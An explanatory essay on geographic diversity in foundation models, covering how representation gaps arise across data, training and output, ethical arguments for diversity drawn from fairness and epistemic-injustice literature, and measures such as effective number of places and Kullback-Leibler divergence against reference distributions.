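# Geographic diversity in foundation models: what it means, why it might be owed and how to measure it

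## What it means for a model to be geographically diverse

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Examples include the GPT language models behind ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. People all over the world use the same few models, wherever the training data came from.

Geographic diversity means including many places, and balancing them, in what a foundation model learns from, represents and produces. A place can be a country, a city or a geographic feature, meaning any nameable thing on the Earth's surface, such as a bay, a valley or a heritage site. Complaints about a lack of geographic diversity also vary. For example, a chatbot may name Japan nearly every time someone asks it for a country, or an image classifier may recognise stoves in the Americas but miss them in East Asia. A representation gap is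 a measured difference between places in how much, how accurately or how variedly a model represents them. The size of the gap seldom shows what caused it.

### From the world to the output

Janowicz (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, suggested that researchers could study foundation models as "(distorted) mirrors" of the society behind their data. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Geographic Diversity of Foundation Models with a Natural Language—based Geo-guessing Experiment*, broke the distortion into steps, such as from the observed world to the digital world and from the sampled world to the learned world. If we add the model's output, the chain has five stages: the world, its digital record, the training sample, the learned representation and the output. Each step can omit or distort places.

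Most houses never appear in photographs online, and those that do are there because somebody had a reason to post them. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, point out that people upload pictures to be exciting or to win engagement, so mundane objects are missing from the digital record before any developer uses it. The developer then collects part of that record, which can introduce sampling bias, a mismatch between the places the training data come from and the places the developer means the model to serve or describe. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, call this representation bias and illustrate it with a model that is trained on data from Regions 1 to 3 and then used in Region 4. Sampling bias depends on the model's purpose, so a tool built only for Malawi and trained only on Malawian photographs has none, even though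 it isn't geographically diverse.

Training turns the sample into a learned representation, which is whatever the trained model has encoded about places. Researchers cannot read this representation directly, so they infer it by probing, either asking the model targeted questions or decoding its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Asking questions is easier, but *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that correct answers alone do not reveal how a model's geographic knowledge is organised. A model could name the right country for a thousand towns and still encode nothing about which of those towns are near each other.

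In the last step, from learned representation to output, a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and the software draws one. This step is easy to forget, partly because engineers call the draw "sampling", a word they also use for selecting training data. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives Japan a probability of 40%, Canada 35% and Brazil 25%. At temperature 1 the answers follow those shares. At 0.3 the shares become roughly 54, 35 and 11%. At zero the answer is always Japan, so a user would never see that the model still encodes Canada and Brazil.

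Real models are more erratic than that. Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Geography According to ChatGPT*, queried GPT-5.1 200 times at temperature 0.3 with "Name a country, please" and got Japan 168 times. With "Please name a country", the most common answer was Canada, with 104. A default is a place that a model returns again and again when any member of the category would do. The training data, including how often they mention Japan, were the same for both wordings, so, as Janowicz and colleagues argue, training data alone do not readily explain the switch from Japan to Canada.

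Image models show more clearly that output can be narrower than what the model has encoded. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) compared two models' pictures of individual US states and state capitals with their pictures for the bare prompt "USA". The models often produced meaningful differences between the named places, but for "USA" they produced a narrow, mostly urban stereotype. Some commercial systems also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model draws anything. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) asked such systems for pictures of Vienna and found that the rewritten prompts included a more varied set of landmarks than the finished images did.

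The chain can also form a loop, because model outputs end up online and become part of the digital record for the next model. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues worried about this feedback in 2024.

### Why one failure can have three explanations

Suppose an image model keeps failing on photographs of houses in Malawi. An obvious possible explanation is sampling bias, meaning that the training sample held few such photographs. If so, adding more photographs from Malawi should help.

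But perhaps the sample held plenty of these photographs, and the model encoded them close to "shed" because small brick buildings with metal roofs were mostly sheds elsewhere in the data. The fault would then be in the learned representation, and adding more of the same photographs might not help much.

Alternatively, the annotators, the people who label training images, may never have counted these buildings as houses. Philosophers call the set of things a category applies to its extension, so the extension of "valley" is all the valleys in the world. The intension is the meaning or definition that determines which things belong. If the annotators used a narrower extension of "house" than Malawians do, the model learned that narrower extension from their labels. A routine test will miss this problem if the same annotators label the test images, because the model's "shed" will match their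 "shed" and be scored as correct.

The Malawian case is invented, but each part of it has some real counterpart. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, and the houses in the photographs varied visibly in size and materials. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, correctly identified 85.8% of all the objects in the European photographs and 78.7% in the African ones. "House" was among the 31 objects whose best or worst regional score fell outside the range expected by chance. Most of the African photographs came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, so these results don't establish anything about Malawi. The seven-point gap also doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

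In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause using Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. They found that the number of training images in a category was only weakly related to how well models recognised it (correlations below 0.25). Mistakes were more closely associated with unusual texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects. Texture set an image apart from typical examples of its category in 7.8% of the African photographs and 2% of the European ones. These findings partly support encoding over shortage as the explanation. But Gustafson and colleagues counted training images per category without splitting them by region. A model could have learned from thousands of images of houses, hardly any of them African, and the correlation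 would look the same.

The evidence is mixed on whether people in different countries label images differently. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports several cases where raters in different countries reached a different consensus, including an image for which 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird" while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Gustafson and colleagues found much less disagreement of this kind when they showed people in six countries the 2,476 Dollar Street images whose labels an annotator had disputed. Annotators from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and annotators from elsewhere 46.8%. So the annotator's home region probably matters little for ordinary household objects, and one should check each category before attributing labeling disagreements to it.

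Schema diversity refers to differences in definitions across regions or cultures. Janowicz contrasts it with diversity of data and gives "forest" and "poverty" as examples of words whose definitions vary with place, time and culture. A thing can move in or out of such a category without visibly changing, so more pictures will not teach a model where the category's boundary lies. Janowicz also notes that contradictory definitions make data harder to combine and may lower accuracy.

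Even a careful attempt to fix a definition changes what it covers. The GeoDE team received too few photographs of stoves until it told contributors that a stove was "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Read literally, this definition leaves out households that cook on wood or charcoal.

A narrow set of generated pictures does not by itself show that a model's categories are narrow. In a test run of 20 prompts for "Forest", Janowicz got mostly foggy, autumnal, pine-like woods from Stable Diffusion, and no rainforest. He did not present this as a representative test. The training photographs may have been mostly of such woods, or the model may have encoded rainforests well and defaulted to pines. Testing whether a model classifies rainforests as forests requires showing it pictures of rainforests.

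### How the definition developed

The idea of geographic diversity began as a criticism of datasets. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) showed that two standard image collections drew heavily on North America and Europe, and urged developers to check a dataset's "geo-diversity" before using it in the developing world. On this view, diversity is a property of the dataset, and one measures it by counting the images from each place.

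In 2024 Liu and colleagues applied the idea of geographic diversity to the model itself. They asked how well a model represents each type of geographic feature, and tested GPT-4 by removing a feature's name from an encyclopedia text and asking the model to supply it. Their notion centred on extension, meaning how many of all existing bays or valleys, for example, the model has encoded well enough to name. They objected that earlier work blamed local failures too readily on biased data and nearly always compared countries. Testing the model also has a practical advantage, since outsiders can do it without access to the training data. They hoped to start a discussion of geographic diversity as an ethical principle, but mostly left the argument for such a principle to others.

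A year later, the same group published the definition that subsequent work builds on. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes geographic diversity as including data from various places and keeping a balance across them, in both learning and generation. Both are needed, because a model could name every country once and then always answer "Japan", or split its answers evenly between only Japan and Canada. To score both at once, the paper borrows a measure from ecology, the effective number of places, which is the number of equally frequent places that would give the same diversity score as the observed output. Ten countries with equal shares count as ten, but if one of them takes 90% of the answers, they count as fewer than two on the versions of the measure that account for balance.

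The effective number is highest when all places get equal shares. The same paper applies a different standard when it faults the models because the prominence of the top places in their output does not match those places' prominence in the real world, which is far from equal. A reference distribution states the shares of attention or accuracy that places ought to have. Geographic bias is a systematic departure, by place, of a model's data, accuracy or output from a stated reference distribution. A model that mentions all places equally often, Tuvalu as much as India, would have the highest effective number but would be badly biased relative to a reference distribution based on population. Liu and colleagues' 2026 review treats how much diversity to expect as an open question.

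The definition has kept changing. In the Vienna study, Liu and colleagues restate it as the number of distinct places plus the balance among them during generation, which drops the half about learning. They also apply it within a single city, with landmarks as the places. Other researchers use the phrase for different things, so two papers that report "geographic diversity" may have measured nothing in common. *GeoDiv* (2026) scores how much generated houses, cars and backgrounds vary within each of 16 countries, and how affluent and well kept they look. A country can score well on variety there even if a model would rarely bring it up unprompted. For models that learn from images of the Earth's surface, *Pretrain Where?* (2026) computes diversity separately over continents, biomes and types of land cover, and finds no consensus on which of these matters for training data.

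### Culture, language and population

Geographic diversity overlaps with cultural, linguistic and demographic diversity because people who share a culture, language or demographic background tend to live near each other. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) treats culture, race, language, politics and religion as traits that can be projected onto a map. This makes geography a convenient way to study all of them, but also makes them easy to confuse.

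Language is the simplest to separate from geography. The 2024 test of GPT-4 used only English texts, so a model could name every valley in that test and still be of no use to someone who asks about one of them in Chichewa. Population is also separate from geography, since an image generator could vary the age, sex and skin colour of the people it draws and put all of them in the same American suburb.

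Culture is harder to separate from geography, since customs often follow borders. But some things vary by place without much cultural difference. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that US states regulate differently. A correct answer for one state can be wrong in the next, even though people in the two states share most of their culture. Conversely, a photograph of a Punjabi wedding in London adds to a dataset's cultural variety, but geographically it is another picture of London.

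In practice, income is the most troublesome confounder in comparisons between regions. In the Dollar Street data, CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income households, and the regions differ in how many poor households they contain. Part of the apparent accuracy gap between Africa and Europe may therefore be a gap between rich and poor households that would also appear within either continent. Measuring that part requires comparing households with similar incomes on both continents.

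## Why geographic diversity might be an ethical requirement

Liu and colleagues asked in 2024 whether AI models benefit people wherever they live or come from, but they named geographic diversity as an ethical principle without arguing for it. There are at least four arguments for it, based on fair service, respect for the people a model depicts, what everyone else learns about the world, and research ethics. These arguments don't all support the same requirement, partly because "diverse" has more than one meaning.

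### Three concepts of diversity

In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish egalitarian, representative and normic diversity. Egalitarian diversity is how evenly a group's members are spread across the available categories. Representative diversity is how closely the group's mix matches that of a chosen reference population. Normic diversity is greater when fewer members belong to the category that people treat as the norm, which may be the majority or just the highest-status group.

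Their example is the 2017 Vaisakhi festival in Vancouver, where most of the roughly 50,000 people there were Sikhs. The crowd had hardly any egalitarian diversity of religion, but it had plenty of normic diversity because the norm in Canada is Christian. If the major Sikh sects attended in proportion to their North American numbers, it had representative diversity too.

Places work the same way. Suppose the world has four regions, and three chatbots divide their mentions among them like this:

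| | North | East | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chatbot A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Chatbot B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chatbot C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Chatbot B has the most egalitarian diversity. Chatbot A comes closest to the population, since a perfect match would require moving only 20% of its mentions, compared with 25% for B and 60% for C. If North is the norm, chatbot C has the most normic diversity. A and C have the same effective number of places because that measure depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which region has each one.

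A model that answered "Chad" to every question would have perfect normic diversity, so that concept makes little sense alone. In practice, people combine concepts of diversity. Steel and colleagues describe how organisers recruited people for a public discussion of a tissue bank in British Columbia. The organisers roughly followed the census, but guaranteed at least two places each to First Nations people and to people with genetic or chronic disabilities, which was more than their proportional share.

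*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) applies the three concepts to AI and argues that people should choose and justify a concept before choosing a measure. People who think a search engine should reflect the world as it is will tend to want representative results. But for some queries, the results shouldn't depend on how common each group is, just as a dictionary doesn't define "surgeon" as a man, no matter how many surgeons are men. Others point out that search results shape beliefs, which is a reason to favour marginalised groups.

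### Equal service

People don't choose where they are born, and most can't easily move. If a model works worse where they live, they are disadvantaged through no fault of their own. So a developer who offers a model to everyone should not let its quality depend on location without a good reason.

Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from Tanzania, where more than 95% of roadways are partially paved dirt roads. The government wanted AI tools to help it decide where to spend its road maintenance budget. Existing algorithms did badly because their developers had trained them on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, so the government and a group of researchers labelled Tanzanian data by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch. Anthony and colleagues worry that smaller or poorer places, which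 have less data and less market power, will often have to accept a faulty model.

The argument is strongest for models that are hard to avoid and marketed for general use. A firm that sells a road-inspection tool only in Austria does no injustice to Tanzanians.

Information is also a good that a model can distribute unfairly. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants. The model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. The answers differed by language, not by place, so two neighbours could get different answers.

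Strictly speaking, this argument is about how well the model works for each person rather than about diversity, so any mix of training data that made the model work equally well for everyone would satisfy it. That mix may not be proportional to population. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that when a small ethnic group appears in the data only in proportion to its numbers, the model may perform worse for that group. The same could happen to a small country, so the argument can justify collecting more data there than its population share, which moves the dataset towards egalitarian diversity. But it gives almost no reason to object if a chatbot names Japan too often, because what a user in Ohio hears about Japan doesn't make the service worse for anyone in Chad.

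### Omission and simplification

People may object to how a model depicts their city even if they never use the model. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani et al., 2025) calls this problem erasure, a term from media studies. Erasure by omission means a culture doesn't appear at all, and erasure by simplification means it appears only in a one-dimensional version. The researchers looked for both in two Google language models, now several generations old, using cities to stand in for cultures.

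To test for simplification, Qadri and colleagues had the model PaLM describe 50 cities, balanced across continents. Five prompts with ten answers each gave 2,500 descriptions, and three raters marked the themes in each one. Of the ten cities with the most descriptions about culture, only two were in Africa or Asia, compared with nine of the ten cities with the fewest. For economic themes, seven of the top ten were in Africa or Asia. Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities and economic themes in 20%. One of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so 21.4% is low. Still, culture came up slightly more often than economics even for African cities, so the descriptions differed in emphasis between continents but did not leave out African culture entirely. The researchers caution that the raters, contractors recruited in India, may not have known enough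 about such varied places.

To test for omission, they asked PaLM 2 questions such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" None of the 280 answers mentioned a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or most of the Pacific. Almost half mentioned a city in Southern Europe. The answers also omitted cities within the favoured regions. Every Northern European recommendation was London, and 94% of the Western European ones were Paris. Southern Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

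Rome is a good answer for a user who likes museums, so if answers like this wrong anybody, they wrong the people they leave out. Qadri and colleagues argue that simplistic stories about a people affect how others treat them, and that colonial powers used such stories about Africa to justify their rule. This argument is about consequences, and one chatbot's contribution to them would be hard to measure.

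Other writers argue that the depiction itself wrongs people. Fricker (2007), in *Epistemic Injustice*, argues that people can be wronged specifically as knowers, and describes two forms of this injustice. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice. Kay and colleagues use the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul, discoloured water that turned out to contain dangerous amounts of lead. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the shared concepts a group needs to understand its experience or explain it to others. *Equity Bias* (2026) gives the example of women in the 1960s who faced sexual harassment at work before there was a term for it.

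Testimonial injustice is a poor fit for a travel assistant that never recommends Kinshasa, because the assistant hasn't disbelieved anyone from there. It fits better where local people have spoken and the model discounts what they said. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) treats it as testimonial injustice when models downrank or mistranslate contributions in less dominant languages.

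Hermeneutical injustice is closer to simplification. Kay and colleagues discuss images generated by Midjourney in which Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and others pose for group selfies, all with the same broad, modern American smile. In their view, the model misrecognised these groups and erased part of their culture. But Fricker's account requires a missing concept, and a shortage of mentions doesn't by itself mean that a concept is missing. People in Nairobi don't lose the words for their own art scene because PaLM's output is more often about trade. They might become unable to make themselves understood abroad if outsiders came to rely on such models for most of what they knew about Nairobi. For now, "lack of recognition" seems a more accurate name for most of what Qadri and colleagues found.

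Fricker's theory also helps to separate this argument from the one about equal service. Maitra (2010) explains in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker's book treats the unfair distribution of education or information as an injustice, but not a distinctively epistemic one. By 2012 Fricker was calling it "distributive epistemic injustice", according to MIT's lecture notes *Epistemic Injustice* (2014), which distinguish it from the testimonial and hermeneutical kinds. On either classification, a resident of Dar es Salaam who gets poor answers about the city has a complaint about service.

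The argument from erasure supports a hybrid concept much like the one in British Columbia. Every culture should appear, though not necessarily in proportion to its population, and those with a history of misrepresentation have a claim to extra weight. Avoiding simplification also requires variety within each place. Qadri and colleagues argue that statistical parity in the data is not enough, because a model can mention a city often and still describe it the same way every time.

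### What everyone else learns

Narrow answers may also harm the people who read them. Following Fricker, Kay and colleagues argue that ignoring some people's knowledge deprives everyone else of it. They expect this loss to grow if people start to use generative models as they now use search engines and encyclopedias.

A model's lack of geographic diversity matters more when many people use it. A thousand geography teachers who each pick a country for a lesson will cover many countries. If they all ask the same chatbot, most of the classes may get Japan. No single class loses much, but together the pupils learn about fewer countries. If the teachers then post their lesson plans online, the next model may learn from them.

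Liu and colleagues warn in their Vienna study that image generators risk a "diversity collapse" as they develop. St. Stephen's Cathedral was the main landmark in 97% of the pictures of Vienna by one recent model, GPT Image 1. But the evidence for a general collapse is thin, because the study covered only one city, with 30 pictures per model, and a newer model, GPT Image 1.5, scored comparatively well once the measure took the similarity of landmarks into account.

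Philosophers of science have a related argument about groups of people. Steel and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Hong and Page in which problem-solvers work in turn, each continuing from where the last one got stuck. Under certain conditions, a random group with varied methods does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga caution that a varied dataset won't help in this way, since photographs don't deliberate or correct one another. Even for human teams, the reviews they cite found effects of diversity ranging from positive to slightly negative.

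The argument therefore depends on whether readers who saw a wider range of places would learn more or notice more of a model's mistakes. This seems likely, but Liu et al. and Qadri et al. tested only models and did not study readers.

If the argument works, it mainly supports egalitarian diversity, since the aim is breadth. It has an exception where the evidence is lopsided. Steel and colleagues mention critics who say journalists misinformed the public by giving climate sceptics as much attention as mainstream climate scientists. Similarly, someone who asks where large earthquakes happen should not get an even spread of countries.

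### Who benefits from the research

Janowicz approaches the subject through five questions that most codes of research ethics share: who benefits, how to avoid or minimise harm, who takes part and whether they have consented, how to protect confidentiality, and how to share the results. In a narrow sense, the first question is about whether a funder gains from a particular finding. Janowicz also reads it broadly, to mean that research should serve the common good of all citizens and use shared, limited resources fairly. He asks why people in Iceland should give their limited supply of cleaner energy to models that may mostly benefit other regions, for example by powering convenience technologies in the United States.

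His views draw heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who reworked Kant's categorical imperative for an age of powerful technology. Jonas held that the effects of our actions should be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". This is a good reason to worry about emissions and people not yet born, but only a weak reason to worry about a chatbot's bias toward Japan, because that bias doesn't threaten the permanence of human life.

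The question about who benefits is more relevant, but developers can answer it by justifying how they share out burdens and benefits, and diversity is only one way to share them more fairly. A company could instead pay Iceland more for its electricity. Existing codes also add little to the case for requiring diversity. Janowicz cites a review of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which 18 covered privacy and only one covered cultural differences in the design of AI systems.

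If research ethics favours any of the three concepts, it is probably representative diversity, with the people who supply the data, energy and labour as the reference population. Because they contribute to the model, they can reasonably expect it to work for them.

### Objections

Places cannot be treated unjustly, so an ethical requirement of geographic diversity has to rest on the people that places stand in for, both those who live there and those who care about them from afar. Liu and colleagues quote UNESCO's statement that World Heritage sites "belong to all the peoples of the world". If people are what matters, a gap that affects all of India is usually worse than an equal gap that affects Tuvalu, and a test on uninhabited valleys has little ethical weight unless it predicts something that affects people. Place is also an imperfect guide to who is badly off. Anthony and colleagues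 trace many of the harms they describe to inequalities of power, which also affect marginalised communities in Europe and North America.

A developer could also close every gap by making the model worse where it works best. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and the 2024 test of GPT-4 happens to illustrate it. Liu and colleagues compared a text-only version of GPT-4 with a version that could also process images, and scored how many World Heritage sites each could name from a description:

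| Region | Text-only version | Version with images |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 41.3% | 26% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 40.7% | 36% |
| Africa | 40% | 37% |
| Europe and North America | 36% | 27% |
| Arab States | 28% | 28% |

The version with images is more equal, with 11 points between its best and worst regions instead of 13, but hardly anyone would call that progress, because it did worse in four regions and no better in the fifth. The usual reply is to give priority to the worst off instead of minimising the gap for its own sake. By that standard the text-only version is better, because its lowest regional score is 28%, compared with 26% for the version with images. Evaluators can guard against the problem by reporting each region's accuracy along with the gap.

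Visibility can also be dangerous. A model that can work out where someone took a photograph may help a relief agency find survivors, but it may also help a government find dissidents. Anthony and colleagues describe a global supply chain that extracts data and value from poorer countries for foreign benefit, with little accountability. Part of the answer is that people who have a claim to good service or recognition can decline it. Janowicz's questions about consent and confidentiality also apply, as does his advice that developers consider the minimum location precision an application needs. But consent is difficult when the subject is a place, because one resident can agree to share photographs of a street that also show the neighbours' houses.

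If the goal is equal service, developers can largely pursue accuracy instead of diversity. But accuracy alone would miss two other problems. Many requests have no single correct answer, so a chatbot that names Japan every time it is asked for a country is repetitive but makes no mistakes. A description can also be accurate but oversimplified. PaLM described Mogadishu through its civil war, and each sentence of such a description could be true even if the whole left out nearly everything else about the city.

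Diversity can also go up as quality goes down, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other. In the Vienna study, DALL·E 2, the oldest model, had the most even spread of landmarks when the measure ignored similarity, but the researchers could identify a landmark in only 67% of its pictures.

Finally, diverse data bring harms as well as benefits, and the harms may fall on the people whom diversity should help. Anthony and colleagues describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, for AI companies, often with little or no access to counselling. Janowicz adds that categories with varying or ambiguous definitions increase the need for data and for complex models. In 2023 he put the emissions from training a large model at hundreds of tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with a world average of about 4.4 tonnes per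 person per year. These harms don't refute any of the four arguments, but they should be weighed against the benefits. A small, well-paid collection aimed at a known failure, such as the one with Tanzania's roads, is much easier to defend than collecting everything from everywhere.

### A basic principle, a derived one or an indicator

If geographic diversity were a basic principle, a more diverse model would be better in one respect even if nobody benefited from it. The objections about valleys and levelling down make this hard to believe. Ecologists, from whom Liu and colleagues borrowed their measure, have had a similar debate. Steel and colleagues report the complaint that an even spread of species, taken by itself, is no longer connected to the reason for studying diversity, which is to understand how ecological communities function.

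Geographic diversity is more plausibly a derived principle, which holds because of what people owe one another. Recognition and shared knowledge both support it as a derived principle, since a model that always leaves out the same places fails on both counts, however accurate it is. For equal service, diversity is better seen as an indicator. If a dataset has hardly any African images, the model may work badly in Africa, and a direct test there can show whether it does.

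Liu and colleagues note in the Vienna study that one can read diversity as uncertainty about which place a model will produce next, and measure it "without invoking ethical considerations". A low score is a criticism of a model only if there is also a reason why the model should have scored higher.

Treating diversity only as an indicator of performance is risky. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga criticise the "business case" for diversity in organisations, which values diversity only when it improves results. This approach treats the absence of diversity as the default and leaves excluded people to prove that including them would improve results. A principle based on what people are owed instead requires the developer to justify excluding them. For example, a company whose travel assistant never recommends anywhere in Central Africa would have to explain why, and it may or may not be enough to say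 that most users prefer Paris.

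## Choosing what each place's fair share is

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to name a country a thousand times, and it names Japan 400 times and Nigeria twice. Whether two is too few depends on how many mentions Nigeria should have had. A reference distribution states the share each country should get. Reporting only the raw differences between countries doesn't avoid choosing one, because those differences are all zero only when every country gets an equal share, which is just one possible standard.

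Suppose the world has three regions, and a model divides its mentions among them like this:

| | Inland | Plains | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the model's users | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the model's mentions | 30% | 30% | 40% |

If fair shares are set by population, the model mentions Inland half as often as it should. If they are set by number of users, it mentions Inland too often and Coast too rarely. If each region should get a third of the mentions, the model is nearly fair.

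### Measuring the distance from a standard

The Kullback-Leibler divergence puts a number on how far the output is from a standard:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share that region i should have and qᵢ is the share it gets. Each region contributes pᵢ times the natural logarithm of pᵢ/qᵢ, and the measure is the sum of these contributions. With population as the standard, Inland contributes 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.416, Plains contributes nothing because its two shares are equal, and Coast contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.139. The total is about 0.28 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

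| Standard | Inland | Plains | Coast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.416 | 0 | −0.139 | 0.28 |
| Users | −0.081 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.03 |
| Equal shares | 0.035 | 0.035 | −0.061 | 0.01 |

A region's term is negative if the model mentions it too often, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only if the output matches the standard exactly. Evaluators should report the regions' shares as well, because the total doesn't show which regions are underrepresented. A simpler measure, the share of mentions that would have to move between regions to match the standard, ranks the three standards in the same order, at 30%, 10% and 7%.

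Swapping p and q raises the result for population from 0.28 to 0.35. In the order used here, the divergence is infinite if the model never mentions a place that should have a share, however small. A few hundred answers will miss most of the world's countries, so an evaluator using a sample has to group small places together or add a small amount to every count. Using the model's probabilities directly avoids this problem, because they are hardly ever exactly zero.

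Accuracy needs different treatment, because a model can get better at answering questions about Inland without getting worse at Coast. The target is usually the same accuracy everywhere, and the reference distribution determines how much each region counts in the average. If the model answers 50% of questions correctly for Inland, 80% for Plains and 90% for Coast, the developer could truthfully advertise an average of 63% (weighted by population), 73% (weighted equally) or 79% (weighted by users).

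### Equal shares and population

Giving every place an equal share requires only a list of places and guarantees that small places are visible. It fits the argument about what everyone else learns.

Giving each country an equal share makes people's shares depend on where borders are drawn. If Inland split into two countries, its people's share of mentions would rise from a third to half, even though the population hadn't changed. A resident of Tuvalu would count for as much as roughly 140,000 residents of India. Giving each square kilometre an equal share, similar to the even spread of points that some spatial statistics use as a baseline, would avoid the problem of borders but give large shares to empty land. Greenland's share would be about two-thirds of India's.

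Setting shares by population treats people, rather than places, as equals. This fits the argument for equal service and is consistent with the objection that only people can be treated unjustly. But small states would almost vanish. Tuvalu would get roughly one mention in 800,000, so no sample of ordinary size could show whether a model had met the standard. Mentioning Tuvalu a tenth as often as the standard requires would add only about three millionths of a nat to the divergence. China and India together would get about 35% of the answers to "Name a country". Uninhabited places would get nothing, even if many people care about them.

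Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) compromised between the two in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They scored how well technology serves each language, relative to the best possible performance, and averaged the scores with adjustable weights. To get each weight, they raised the language's number of speakers to a power τ (tau) and divided by the sum of the results for all languages, so τ = 1 weights languages by speakers and τ = 0 weights them equally. Applying this formula to the three regions with τ = 0.5 gives Inland 47%, Plains 33% and Coast 19%, and the model's divergence from that standard is 0.11 nats.

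The choice of τ changes which languages developers should work on next. When languages were weighted by number of speakers (τ = 1), Blasi and colleagues found that the priorities included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well but which have so many speakers that small improvements add up. Intermediate values favoured languages like Amharic and Yoruba, and values near zero favoured those of very small communities, such as Warlpiri. The formula doesn't determine which τ is right. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses τ = 1 with the stated aim of measuring the benefit to all speakers.

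### An early test against population

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues used population to define when a language model erases a country. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "I live in", and computed the probability that each country's name would come next. A country counted as erased if its share of the population was more than three times its share of the probability. Their erasure score was the sum of the Kullback-Leibler terms for the erased countries only.

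They chose a threshold of three because it brought the erasure score close to the full divergence for all their models, and they acknowledged that this was a mathematical heuristic. They also mentioned a US hiring guideline that treats a selection rate that is 80% of another group's as substantially different, which would put the threshold at 1.25. Inland, whose share of people is twice its share of mentions, would count as erased under the hiring guideline's threshold but not under theirs.

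Their population figures counted only English speakers, because the models had learned from English text. The figures came from a Wikipedia list that covered 127 countries, and most of the missing countries were in central Africa. Such figures are often self-reported and mix fluent speakers with beginners.

The ten models were versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and OpenLLaMA, all small and old by current standards. Schwöbel and colleagues tested them with 955 wordings. They reported results for each wording for one model, and its amount of erasure varied but never reached zero. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Of the 127 countries, 105 were not erased in any model, while Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were erased in all ten. A count of erased countries gives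 Eswatini and Nigeria equal weight, but the erasure score weights countries by population, so Eswatini hardly affects it.

To look for a cause, the researchers counted how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX and the Pile both had an erasure score of 0.46 when measured against population, but GPT-NeoX scored only 0.08 when measured against the Pile. So the model mostly reproduced the frequencies in its training data, and it was biased relative to population but nearly unbiased relative to that data. Those frequencies follow population only loosely. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.52 between countries' populations and how often their names occur in an extract of the Pile. Schwöbel and colleagues said that they had shown a correlation between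 data and output but had not established the cause.

They then trained the smallest GPT-2 further to minimise the erasure score. Average erasure on held-out wordings fell from 0.61 to below 0.01, though it fell less when those wordings used different verbs. The model became about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Forcing every country to match its population share, instead of correcting only the erased ones, made it almost 20% worse. Changing the temperature alone hardly helped. The training and test sentences were all about where somebody lives or comes from, so the result doesn't show that the model would give more varied travel advice. But it suggests that developers can train a model towards almost any reference distribution, which makes it more important to choose a good one.

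Qadri and colleagues also used population in their 2025 study of erasure. They objected that London and Paris crowded out other cities even though each holds less than 10% of its region's people.

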